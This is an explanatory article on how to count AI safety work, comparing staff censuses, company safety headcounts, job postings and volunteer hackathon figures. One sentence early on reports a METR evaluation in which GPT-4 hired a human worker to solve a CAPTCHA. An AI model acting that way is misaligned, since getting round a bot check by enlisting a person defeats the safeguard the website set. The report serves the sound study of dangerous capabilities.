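# How to measure contributions to AI safety work by volunteers and AI labs

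## Who does AI safety work, and what there is to measure

AI safety is research and practical work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse, or a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. AI companies, nonprofits, universities and governments employ people to do this work, and volunteers do it in their spare time. Measuring a contribution means putting a figure on what one of these people or groups adds. The figure may be the number of staff, hours, papers or test results, or, in principle, how much less likely a disaster has become.

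According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. These figures don't come from an official register, and anyone who wants to know the size of the field mostly has to search websites, staff pages and LinkedIn profiles, then decide whom to count.

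### The kinds of contributor

Safety staff at AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic work on the models their employers build. They look for ways to make a model do what its developers intend. They also test it for dangerous abilities before release, block misuse afterwards and guard it against theft. Much of this work happens on systems that nobody outside the company can access.

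Independent nonprofits do some of the same testing from outside. METR, for instance, develops evaluations, structured tests of whether an AI system could be dangerous. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes one in which OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A METR researcher carried out the model's browser actions and corrected its bad reasoning, so even a finding about what an AI can do took human working hours. Other nonprofits teach or work on policy. BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety with a team of seven. MATS runs a fellowship for people who want to become safety researchers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded by a former congressman, does policy work in Washington with 34 employees, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who spent several weeks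 mapping the field for MATS.

Academics publish research and train new researchers. A professor who spends most of the week on research can still train dozens of students. Many academics split their time between safety and other machine learning work, which makes their share of all safety work hard to estimate. Governments have become involved more recently, and Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models and advise officials.

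Volunteers do AI safety work unpaid, usually part-time. They lead course discussions, organize student groups and local meetups, write code for open projects and look for failures in released models. Some of these efforts grow, as MATS did after starting as a part-time project of Stanford students. Volunteers differ from research fellows, who typically get a stipend for a few months of training, and from bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay for reporting flaws. According to 80,000 Hours, two training organizations, Kairos and Constellation, estimated that around 2,000 fellows would go through AI safety research programs in 2026, compared with around 300 in non-research programs.

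Some people who push for safer AI aren't paid to work on safety. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now*, Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, calls for more employees who object to their own company's conduct, more investigative journalists, and more experts and advocates who explain in public what the companies are doing wrong. He thinks such work has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it, but checking that claim would require measuring both the results and the effort. Support work is also hard to measure, because an assistant who frees up a senior researcher's time contributes to safety research without doing any of the research. Besides assisting an executive, the ways to help that 80,000 Hours lists include operations management, grantmaking and earning money to donate.

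### From people to reduced risk

People who work on AI safety spend hours producing outputs, such as a paper, a piece of software, a report of a flaw or a trained student. Other people use these outputs, which lowers the risk from AI if all goes well. Anyone measuring contributions uses the hours, the outputs or their use as a proxy for the reduction in risk.

Aid agencies have used a similar chain for decades. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide to evaluating development projects, lists the stages as inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. It uses definitions that the aid committee of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, first developed in 2002. In AI safety, the people are inputs, their hours of work are activities, use by others is an outcome, and reduced risk is the impact. INTRAC warns that agencies use the terms inconsistently, so one organization's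 "outcome" may be another's output. It is reasonable to borrow the terms for AI safety because the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* recommends them for any field of public policy.

In a hypothetical project, a hundred volunteers each work two hours a week for 50 weeks, and together they write a set of tests that catches one kind of dangerous chatbot answer.

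| Step | In the invented case | How an outsider could find out |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 volunteers | Read the sign-up list |
| Hours | 10,000 in a year | Ask the volunteers, or collect timesheets |
| Outputs | One set of tests | Look at the public code |
| Use by others | Two companies run the tests and fix what they find | Ask the companies, which may decline to answer |
| Reduced risk | Less harm from chatbots than there would have been | Estimate what would have happened without the tests |

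Each row of the table is closer to what matters than the row above it, and harder to observe. Organizations fully control their inputs, activities and outputs but only partly control outcomes, according to the OECD's *Managing for sustainable development results*. The volunteers can write the tests but cannot make a company run them, and they may never learn that one did. The bottom row is harder still to measure, because catastrophes that did not happen cannot be counted, and the companies might have found the same flaw themselves a month later.

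Funding and staff numbers are a poor guide to how much an organization contributes to AI safety. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, by a contractor who mapped the field for MATS, describe Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence. It had raised $3 billion in two years and had an estimated 50 employees, but its entire public output appeared to be a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. The company may be doing valuable safety work in private, but an outsider cannot tell. The notes also describe CnAISDA, a network through which Chinese AI institutions represent their country abroad and advise its government. It had no staff and almost no budget, yet the contractor thought it worked.

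Some people try to calculate further down the chain. 80,000 Hours does this for BlueDot Impact, whose courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. It reasons that if the courses made each of those people around 10 percent more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The arithmetic is about right, since about 909 out of 1,000 people would have joined anyway, which leaves 91. But the 10 percent is an assumption, and at 2 percent the estimate falls to about 20 careers. The estimate also counts people at work, which is the top of the chain again. Teaching and mentoring lead to other people's future work, which still has to reach someone who uses it.

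Safety work can also increase risk. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think the field has mostly done harm so far, for example by advertising the economic potential of AI and so speeding up its progress. Counts of staff and hours can't show such harm because they are never negative.

### Units for people and for work

Headcount is the number of people who do a kind of work, whatever their hours or results. The invented group has a headcount of 100. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same. OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook for measuring research and development, defines headcount and FTE as separate measures. Its definition of research personnel includes technicians and directly contributing support staff as well as researchers. A count of AI safety workers also needs a rule on whether to include such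 staff, and totals from two sources may differ only because their rules differ.

A researcher-year is 2,000 hours of research work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks), whoever does it. The hundred volunteers supply

100 people × 2 hours × 50 weeks = 10,000 hours,

and 10,000 divided by 2,000 is five researcher-years. That assumes they spend every hour on research. If a quarter of the time goes on scheduling and setting up software, the total drops to 3.75. Paid staff need the same discount. Someone on a full-time contract who spends half the week in management meetings is one FTE and supplies half a researcher-year over the year.

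Headcount and FTE can differ widely. If each of the 2,000 research fellows of 2026 had a full-time, three-month fellowship, as one policy fellowship in the field offers, they would amount to 500 FTEs over the year. Headcounts built from staff lists can also count some people more than once and miss others. In the mapping for MATS, one funder held a high position at four organizations and would have been counted four times in a simple sum, while the contractor doing the mapping was not on any list.

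A count of researcher-years doesn't distinguish brilliant work from wasted work. Effective work is work adjusted for what makes an hour more or less useful, such as skill, relevance, computing power and access to models. The adjustment matters because people in this field are not interchangeable. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise juniors limits what AI safety organizations can do. Where supervisors are scarce, hiring another junior may add very little effective work, while hiring another supervisor could make several existing staff more productive. Measuring effective work requires choosing quality weights (one person's hour might count as three of another's), and those weights are more open to dispute than a count of hours.

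### What falls under "AI safety"

The scope of a count is the rule for which work it includes as AI safety. For example, an AI company might employ one person to test whether a model would help somebody design a dangerous pathogen, another to check a hiring tool for racial bias, a third to moderate abusive images, and a fourth to try to stop a chatbot from inventing facts. A count limited to catastrophic risk from advanced systems would include only the first person. A count that also covered misuse, bias, content moderation and reliability would include all four, making the company's safety staff appear four times as large with no new hires.

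Published counts differ in this way. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) estimated 400 FTEs, up from an earlier 300, and counted only direct work on reducing existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. 80,000 Hours uses "AI safety" for any work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, including policy work. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column in Mint by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion, gives figures based on a wider definition. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public sources for company staff who align AI tools with human values, keep them secure, or try to prevent them from sending users into psychosis.

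A research topic can fit more than one scope. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* points out that research into why models act as they do might help to stop a future system from seizing power and a present one from discriminating. Organizations are also hard to classify. Non-Trivial, an online incubator for young researchers, also supports projects on climate, biosecurity and global health, and estimates put the AI share of its funding and effort at 10 to 25 percent. The contractor working for MATS found it odd to count a fifth of such an organization as part of the field, and expected cases like it to become far more common.

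The best-known recent estimate of the AI safety workforce is 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025. 80,000 Hours suspects this is too low because it counts only organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, and believes a few thousand people focus on the most important risks. Benjamin Todd, answering a reader's question online, likewise put the number working on misalignment (AI systems with goals their makers did not intend) at thousands rather than tens of thousands. Both figures are informed guesses, and because Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, his is hardly independent confirmation.

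### Who wants the numbers

Funders want to know where the next grant would do the most good. MATS paid a contractor to map annual spending as well as headcount for every organization the contractor could find. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, asked several hundred people who work in the field how they got into it. According to 80,000 Hours, over 60 percent named a specific project that recruits or trains people for the field as one of the main influences. This is some evidence that such projects work, but the survey left out everyone who took a course and then did something else.

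People choosing a career use the totals to judge how crowded the field is. 80,000 Hours compares its estimate of a few thousand AI workers with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 of the World Health Organization. It concludes that each additional person can make a bigger difference in AI. The comparison is loose, because the charity's figure includes accountants and receptionists, while the AI figure is for people focused on particular risks. Environmental work as a whole would probably still have more people than AI safety if support staff were excluded.

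Critics of AI companies want to compare the companies' safety promises with their safety staffing. Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but declined to give their own figures. Mint reported that Anthropic also said its safety work runs through all its key teams. If so, counting people in safety jobs will miss some of that work, and outsiders can't tell how much.

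The choice of measure also matters to the dispute over releasing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter it. Supporters of release argue that outsiders can then study and repair the model, so they have reason to want a measure that includes the work of students, hobbyists and small labs. Opponents worry that release also lets anyone remove a model's protections, so they have reason to ask how much of the outsiders' work reduces risk, and whether paid staff with private access would have done it anyway. Counting people makes the case for release look stronger than counting their time does, because a hundred people sounds like a large team even if their work adds up to only five researcher-years.

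## Counting paid safety staff

Stephen McAleese estimated that there were 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2025, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which was posted online. A similar count by McAleese in 2022 found about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Technical work means research on AI systems themselves, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Non-technical work covers policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese published the list with a number beside each name, so anyone can check each entry.

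### From a list of names to a total

McAleese used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organizations, then visited their websites himself. For each one, he checked the team page, LinkedIn, and the organization's outputs and the people associated with them. He told a reader that the number of FTEs he chose was "an intuitive guess based on this information". The figures also look like guesses, since 23 of the 69 rows in the corrected technical table have exactly 5 or 10 FTEs.

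The technical rows add up to 629. Three of the groups had closed by 2025, with 25 FTEs between them, which leaves

629 − 25 = 604 active technical FTEs.

McAleese counts 49 non-technical organizations and 500 FTEs in the text, but 45 organizations and 489 FTEs in the table. The difference is too small to matter, since either FTE figure plus the 604 technical FTEs rounds to 1,100.

Britain's AI Security Institute has the largest technical entry, with 50 FTEs. Anthropic follows with 40, METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research with 30 each. OpenAI has 15 and Meta 5. The four big AI companies on the list have 90 of the 604 technical FTEs, about 15 percent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that most technical safety work happens outside the companies that build the most powerful models.

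That conclusion depends on whom McAleese counts at a company. When a reader was surprised by the low numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, McAleese said he had worked from the companies' research agendas and publications, and had included teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He conceded that he might be underestimating the numbers at companies that had grown fast, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. This method could easily miss a team that blocks misuse of a chatbot and publishes nothing.

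### Errors and omissions

Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs AI safety hackathons, appeared twice in the first version of the table, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. When a reader asked whether one row was for the core team and the other for hackathon volunteers, McAleese replied that it was a mistake. The corrected table has a single row of 30, and the total of active technical FTEs fell from 620 to 604. The error hardly affects the total, but it matters when comparing groups. With 10, 30 or 40 FTEs, Apart would be a third the size of Google DeepMind's safety team, the same size, or larger.

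Most volunteers are missing from the table. EleutherAI, a research group that grew out of an online community of volunteers, has 5 FTEs, and the protest group PauseAI has 20. A student team at Harvard has 5, but no other student group has its own row. Volunteer time can be counted in FTEs, since a person who gives two hours a week for 50 weeks is a twentieth of an FTE. But team pages mostly list staff, so a count that starts from them will miss most people who help in their spare time.

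The printed tables also leave out some paid staff. They have no row for Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose 34 employees would have made it the third-largest non-technical entry, or for BlueDot Impact, Safe Superintelligence or Elon Musk's company xAI. But McAleese gives 10 FTEs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that the contractor working for MATS found to have no staff. He gives 25 to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center in Cambridge. Someone who works there told him that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the governance of advanced AI, which would make the figure about 6. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each such organization worked on AI safety and might have guessed too high, but the corrected table still has 25.

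An academic who does technical safety research raised a broader objection, which 80,000 Hours shares, that McAleese had counted the people who work at AI safety organizations. Plenty of safety research happens in university departments and institutes that don't use the label, and some employees of AI safety organizations do other things. The academic expected the count to miss more people than it wrongly included. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organizations as a proxy for the size of the field. He said his count would miss, for example, a language model researcher who divides the week between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. The academic answered that it also misses some people who work on safety more or less full time, because neither they nor their employers call the work safety.

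The academic is probably right that the count is too low. It overcounts the Chinese network and the Cambridge center by a total of about 29 FTEs, but one Washington policy group it omits is larger than that. The total number of people it misses is harder to estimate, because finding them would mean reading what thousands of machine learning researchers publish and deciding which of it is safety research.

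### The growth curve

To show how the field had grown since 2010, McAleese needed yearly figures, but he had them only for 2025, so he assumed each organization had always been its 2025 size. This gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The organizations that existed in 2015 total 56 FTEs, more than half of them at DeepMind. A reader who remembered the field then told McAleese it had at most 30 people, and he agreed that his number was too high. In 2022 he had instead assumed that each organization started with one FTE and grew linearly, which would give DeepMind about 11 in 2015.

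He then fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals, which assumes they grow by the same percentage each year. For technical FTEs the rate was 21 percent, which doubles the total about every 3.6 years. But the early totals are too high, so the estimated growth rate is too low.

Other ways of calculating growth from the same figures give different rates. McAleese's published totals, 300 in 2022 and 604 in 2025, imply growth of 26 percent a year. In the 2025 table, the groups that existed in 2022 have 386 FTEs, and using that as the 2022 total gives growth of only 16 percent a year.

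Neither calculation is sound. The 2022 count was limited to work on existential risk, while the 2025 count includes research on misuse. The 2022 count also had a catch-all line for independent researchers, people in training programs and academics elsewhere, which the 2025 tables lack. McAleese estimated that group at about 80 people after looking up who had posted on a research forum. The flaw in the 16 percent figure is that it assumes no organization has grown since 2022.

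For non-technical work, the gap is wider. Growth from 100 to 500 FTEs in three years would be 71 percent a year, but McAleese reports about 30 percent, based on a straight line fitted to the years since 2010. A straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling, and 30 percent can only be some kind of average. His one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on his list is the number of researchers with the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, which rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 by 2025. But adding a tag to a profile takes a few seconds, and people may do it because the subject has become fashionable.

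McAleese also checked the forecast he had made in 2022. His old model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. He first counted 620 and then, after the correction, 604, so the model fell short by

(604 − 484) ÷ 604 = 20 percent.

The field may have grown faster than he expected. But his forecast was also too low partly because his later list was longer, and some of the organizations he added were already operating in 2022.

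Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept going up. The reader argued that if McAleese always discovers people late, he is probably missing many now, and the true number could be 50 to 100 percent higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese said he revised the estimates because he had included more organizations and changed his assumption about their early size. The added organizations fit the reader's argument, but the changed assumption weakens it because it raised past totals without the discovery of anyone new.

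In the discussion, a reader compared McAleese's 21 percent growth rate with an estimate of 30 to 40 percent a year for researchers who make AI more capable, which would mean that safety is falling behind. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because McAleese's rate could be 16 or 26 percent with a different baseline.

Even a perfect total wouldn't show whether the field is large enough. When a reader contrasted the field's size with the far larger number of people in climate-related jobs, McAleese cited the Human Genome Project, which he put at about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, at about 2,000. He got these figures from ChatGPT. He argued that a few thousand focused people can solve a major technical problem, though he also mentioned the law of gravitation, discovered by one person, and the Apollo program, which involved about 400,000 FTEs.

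### Several counts of one company

Most of the uncertainty about paid staff comes from the big AI companies, which rarely publish figures. OpenAI is the best documented, because former employees and a board member have publicly given numbers.

The earliest of these comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. Goldman (2024) reported in the Fortune article *Exodus at OpenAI* that, according to Kokotajlo, about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and only about 16 remained by August. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo counted people who study how to keep such future systems from causing a catastrophe. He left out the OpenAI staff who, Goldman noted, work on the safety of current products.

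The two groups' work overlaps. According to Goldman, some of the best methods for stopping today's models from writing malware or giving instructions for bioweapons came from researchers whose main concern was AGI. A fall from 30 to 16 could therefore also affect current products. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the worry about AGI overblown. Someone who agrees with them would find a count of staff working on present-day harms more useful.

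OpenAI board member Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, gave a much larger number in May 2026, when he testified in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI that about 200 people at the company work on safety. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) lists the teams he described. Safety systems builds guardrails and runs evaluations. Preparedness handles the company's framework for dangerous capabilities, and alignment helps train models to act in line with human values. Model policy writes the model spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Other teams carry out investigations.

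Besides McAleese's figure, the main outside count of Anthropic's safety staff comes from a search Glass.ai ran for Parmy Olson's March 2026 column. The search found 373 safety workers, 119 of them at Anthropic, according to Mint. Anthropic replied that this "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. Google DeepMind said only that an extensive team contributed across the company.

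| Company | Count | Who is in it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 30, falling to about 16 in August 2024 | People working on the safety of future AGI | Kokotajlo, in Goldman |
| OpenAI | 15 technical and 10 governance FTEs in 2025 | Full-time technical safety teams, plus policy staff | McAleese |
| OpenAI | About 200 in May 2026 | Guardrails, evaluations, preparedness, alignment, model policy, investigations | Kolter, in The Verge Today |
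| Anthropic | 40 technical FTEs in 2025 | Full-time technical safety and interpretability teams | McAleese |
| Anthropic | 119 in March 2026 | Anyone whose public traces suggest safety work | Glass.ai, in Mint |
| Google DeepMind | 30 technical and 10 governance FTEs in 2025 | Full-time technical safety teams, plus policy staff | McAleese |
| Google DeepMind | More than 40 | The company's safety team | A reader's comment to McAleese |

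If the OpenAI rows were read as a time series, safety staff would appear to halve in 2024 and then grow more than tenfold. Hiring probably explains some of the increase, since the whole company grew, but much of it comes from a broader definition of safety staff. Most people who write guardrails for ChatGPT would not be in Kokotajlo's count, and few would be in McAleese's.

If McAleese had used 200 for OpenAI instead of 15, his technical total would have risen from 604 to 789, and OpenAI's share of it from 2.5 percent to 25 percent. That substitution would overstate OpenAI's share, because some of the 200 do policy work and he didn't count the equivalent teams elsewhere. But it shows that his figure of 15 percent for the big companies could easily be several times too low.

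Kolter's figure and Glass.ai's are easier to reconcile. Subtracting Anthropic's 119 from 373 leaves 254 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together. If 200 of them were at OpenAI, the other two would have 54, which is possible given McAleese's estimate of 40 FTEs at Google DeepMind. But Mint gives no separate figures for these three companies, and OpenAI called the estimates too low.

### When a company dissolves a safety team

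In 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than humans. The company promised the team 20 percent of its computing power for safety research. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. It later closed its AGI Readiness team too. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reported that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in the Musk case that she left at the end of 2024 after the company disbanded two of its safety teams. In February 2026 OpenAI broke up a third, the seven-person Mission Alignment team, and reassigned its members, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026).

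Someone who tracks safety work by team name would record each of these as the loss of a whole team, which overstates the loss if members continue the work elsewhere in the company. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some people who stayed after Superalignment ended had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of the research from Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Their agreement makes the claim more credible, since Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI and Kolter sits on its board. But neither said how much of the research had survived, and a researcher who moves to a product team may keep a safety title while doing quite different work.

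A researcher who leaves one company may join another. Leike went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, who had founded OpenAI's model policy team, later joined him there, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Such a move lowers OpenAI's count by one and raises Anthropic's by one, while the number of safety researchers in the world stays the same. Adding counts from different dates can include the same person twice. For example, an OpenAI staff list from before Vallone's move and an Anthropic list from after it would both include Vallone.

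A headcount can also understate the importance of small changes in staff. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* about the resignation of David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models. OpenAI fired three safety researchers the same week. These four people are 2 percent of Kolter's "about 200", so an estimate that rough might not change at all. Yet Robinson's job was to tell the public what the company's safety tests had found, and he resigned because he thought the company wasn't being careful enough.

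### What a share of staff depends on

The safety staff Glass.ai counted make up about 3.4 percent of all staff at the four companies it searched. Olson concludes that spending on safety looks negligible compared with spending on making AI more powerful.

Glass.ai tried to count generously, looking beyond obvious job titles to people with vague ones such as "member of technical staff". According to Mint, it also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who had taken part in bug bounties. These additions make the percentage harder to interpret. Bug bounty hunters usually don't work for the companies, and few look for flaws full time, so leaving them out would lower the share. But Glass.ai could also miss employees who have no public profile, as the column acknowledges, and including them would raise it.

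The total number of employees can change quickly. An org chart of Anthropic that The Information last updated in May 2026 gives the company around 3,000 employees, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that the company's securities filing gives about 5,300 on September 30. Glass.ai's 119 people are 4 percent of 3,000 and 2.2 percent of 5,300. To keep the share at 4 percent, Anthropic would have needed about 210 safety workers by the end of September. It may well have had that many, since a company growing so quickly presumably hires safety staff too, but dividing an old count of safety staff by a newer, larger total makes the share seem to shrink whether or not it has.

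OpenAI shows the same effect. It planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish, nearly double the number it had in March. Kolter's 200 people would be close to 5 percent of the March workforce and 2.5 percent of the planned one.

Total staff may also be the wrong comparison. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, of whom 1,000 do research and engineering on its models, and 200 of those 1,000 work on safety. Safety staff make up 5 percent of all employees and 20 percent of those who work on the models. If the company hires 1,000 salespeople, the first figure drops to 4 percent and the second doesn't change. The second is therefore a better guide to how the company divides its technical effort. Olson wants to know where the companies put their money, and the share of all employees is a better guide to how a company divides its payroll, so it suits her purpose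 reasonably well, although salaries differ and computing power also costs a great deal.

The share of staff who work on safety is also hard to compare between companies, because companies employ different kinds of people. Google's existing sales organization sells Google DeepMind's models, so DeepMind needs few salespeople. DeepMind would therefore have a higher safety share than a company with its own sales force, even if both had the same number of researchers and the same number of people working on safety. Similarly, xAI recruits its own data labelers, while its rivals mostly pay other firms to label their training data.

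Then there is the safety work of people with other jobs, which Anthropic brought up in its reply to Mint. Outsiders can't measure it, but they can work out how much it might matter. If Anthropic had 3,000 employees and 119 worked on safety full time, there were 2,881 others. If each of them spent 5 percent of working time on safety, about two hours a week, that would come to

2,881 × 0.05 = 144 FTEs,

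more than the dedicated staff. At 1 percent it would be 29. Without timesheets or a survey, the true figure could be anywhere in this range or outside it. A company can also describe almost any quality control as safety, so a self-reported figure would need a clear scope and some examples of what employees had counted.

AI systems now also do part of the work. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing Anthropic's amended filing, that the company's staff increasingly use the AI model Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits. Staff counts leave out that work, and the same amount of testing may require fewer people.

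Olson writes that about a dozen people, or 0.3 percent of a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's research on protein folding, which brought its chief executive a Nobel Prize. She uses the example to argue that technology companies get outsized praise for humanitarian projects with few staff. It is at least as good an argument against judging research by the share of employees working on it. She also notes that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, an 84-page document on how the model should behave. The small number of authors doesn't show whether Anthropic took enough care over the document.

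### Job advertisements

Job postings show which roles a company is trying to fill, even if it won't discuss its current staff. The research institute Epoch AI collected open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports that sales and related roles made up 31 percent of openings at Anthropic, up from 17 percent a year earlier, and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 18 percent. Research made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

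These percentages give some idea of the kinds of staff the companies wanted, but they don't separate safety from other research. Denain and Hutcheson also report that OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, which were 3 percent of its listings. That implies roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. Even if a fifth of the research openings had been for safety, there would have been only about ten, too few to show a trend from one year to the next. Some safety jobs, such as investigating misuse, might also not be listed under research.

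Counting job advertisements also doesn't tell us how many people work on safety. A company might hire ten people from one listing for a research engineer, or nobody, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, and 20 openings could belong to a large team that is growing or to a team that doesn't exist yet. High turnover also inflates the count. If half of a safety team resigned, the company would advertise for replacements, and someone counting advertisements would wrongly conclude that interest in safety had surged.

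Job advertisements are more useful for checking a company's claims. If a company says its safety teams are growing, it should be trying to hire for them, and an outsider can save its careers page every month and count the safety roles. The advertisements also give more detail than most LinkedIn profiles. They can show whether a "safety" role involves researching how to control future systems, testing systems before release or moderating users' messages, the distinction that separates Kokotajlo's 16 people from Kolter's 200.

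## Counting volunteers and their hours

An organization that relies on volunteers may not know how many it has, because volunteers sign no contract and rarely say when they stop. An AI company can look up how many people it employs, even if it won't publish the number. A volunteer organization can count everyone who signs up, or only those who turn up, finish something, or come back. These totals can differ by a factor of ten or more.

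### From signing up to coming back

At Apart Research's weekend hackathons, teams try out a research idea and write a short report. In June 2026 it held one for Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific, with local groups hosting participants in 17 cities. AI Safety México, which ran the hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara, reports that 106 people registered and 65 attended. They submitted 19 projects, and one went on to Apart's fellowship. Projects had about three authors on average, so the Mexican hubs had 106 volunteers if everyone who registered is counted, but perhaps three if only people whose project went on to the fellowship are counted.

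For all its hackathons up to November 2025, Apart Research gives these totals:

| What Apart counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Participants in 45 hackathons | Over 5,000 |
| Reports submitted | 485 |
| Hackathon participants supported in the Studio since December 2024 | 45 |
| Fellows | 105 |
| Peer-reviewed papers by fellows | 22 |
| Job placements | 30 |

In the Studio, participants spend four to six weeks turning a hackathon idea into a research proposal. Fellows then spend four to six months turning a proposal into a paper. Apart designed the program to narrow because it would rather give a lot of help to a few promising people than a little to everyone.

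A report has several authors, so the share of participants who finished one is higher than the one in ten you get by dividing 485 reports by 5,000 participants. At the Mexican average of 3.4 people per project, the reports would have about 1,660 authors, or a third of the participants. The other two thirds may have signed up without attending, or attended without finishing a report. Some may also be repeat counts, since someone who joined five hackathons could be counted five times.

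Apart probably also counted some people who had only signed up. In its November appeal for donations, it said its largest hackathon had over 1,000 participants, but that hackathon was taking place the same weekend. In 2023, Apart had over 1,000 participants and 170 projects, or one project for every six people. Subtracting those from Apart's totals leaves about 4,000 participants and 315 reports for all other years, or one report for every 13 people. Leaving out the unfinished hackathon brings that to one for every ten. Either a smaller share of participants were finishing projects, or Apart had started to count participants more loosely.

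The rows also don't all date from the same month. In an earlier appeal in 2025, Apart Research reported 3,500 participants, 26 placements, and the same 105 fellows and 22 papers. In November it reported 1,500 more participants but no more papers, even though it mentioned a new paper at a major conference. Anyone measuring growth from the two appeals would conclude that Apart was attracting far more people and publishing nothing.

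### A weekend in Bogotá

The Bogotá hub of the June 2026 hackathon shows how a group shrinks over one weekend. Of the 179 people who applied, 33 came on the first day. By Sunday, the day of a national election in Colombia, 24 were still working. About 15 presented their projects that evening, and 12 stayed until five in the morning to finish their submissions. In the end, 25 people submitted a total of 11 reports.

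Most were new to the field. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, nine had at most taken a course or read about AI safety, and only two had published any work on it. Even so, the hub's teams won four of the 13 awards given across 216 submissions. Two of those were top prizes, but Apart had reserved three of the six top prizes for Latin America, so they show only that the teams did well in their region. Six of the hub's 11 projects scored in the top fifth of all submissions, which is better evidence that the teams did well overall.

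A headcount at the door would have given 33 volunteers, and a count of authors would have given 25. Neither count includes the speakers, the mentors or the organizer, a political scientist with a full-time job who prepared the event over six weeks of evenings and weekends.

### From participants to researcher-years

Apart doesn't collect timesheets, so turning its participants into researcher-years requires a guess about their hours. A hackathon lasts about 48 hours, and participants sleep, eat and listen to talks. If each of the 5,000 worked for 20 hours, they supplied

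5,000 people × 20 hours = 100,000 hours,

which is 50 researcher-years over the whole period. This is an illustration and not an estimate, because both numbers on the left are uncertain. The table shows the result in researcher-years for other assumptions.

| Who counts | 10 hours each | 20 hours each | 30 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 participants | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 3,070 people, if the 5,000 were sign-ups and as many came as in Mexico | 15 | 31 | 46 |
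| 1,660 authors of reports | 8 | 17 | 25 |

Apart had been running for about three years by then, so 50 researcher-years would be like having 17 full-time researchers throughout. Apart's own staff was about four people in November 2025. (The 2025 census of the field gave it 30 FTEs, which is hard to explain unless some of them were fellows.)

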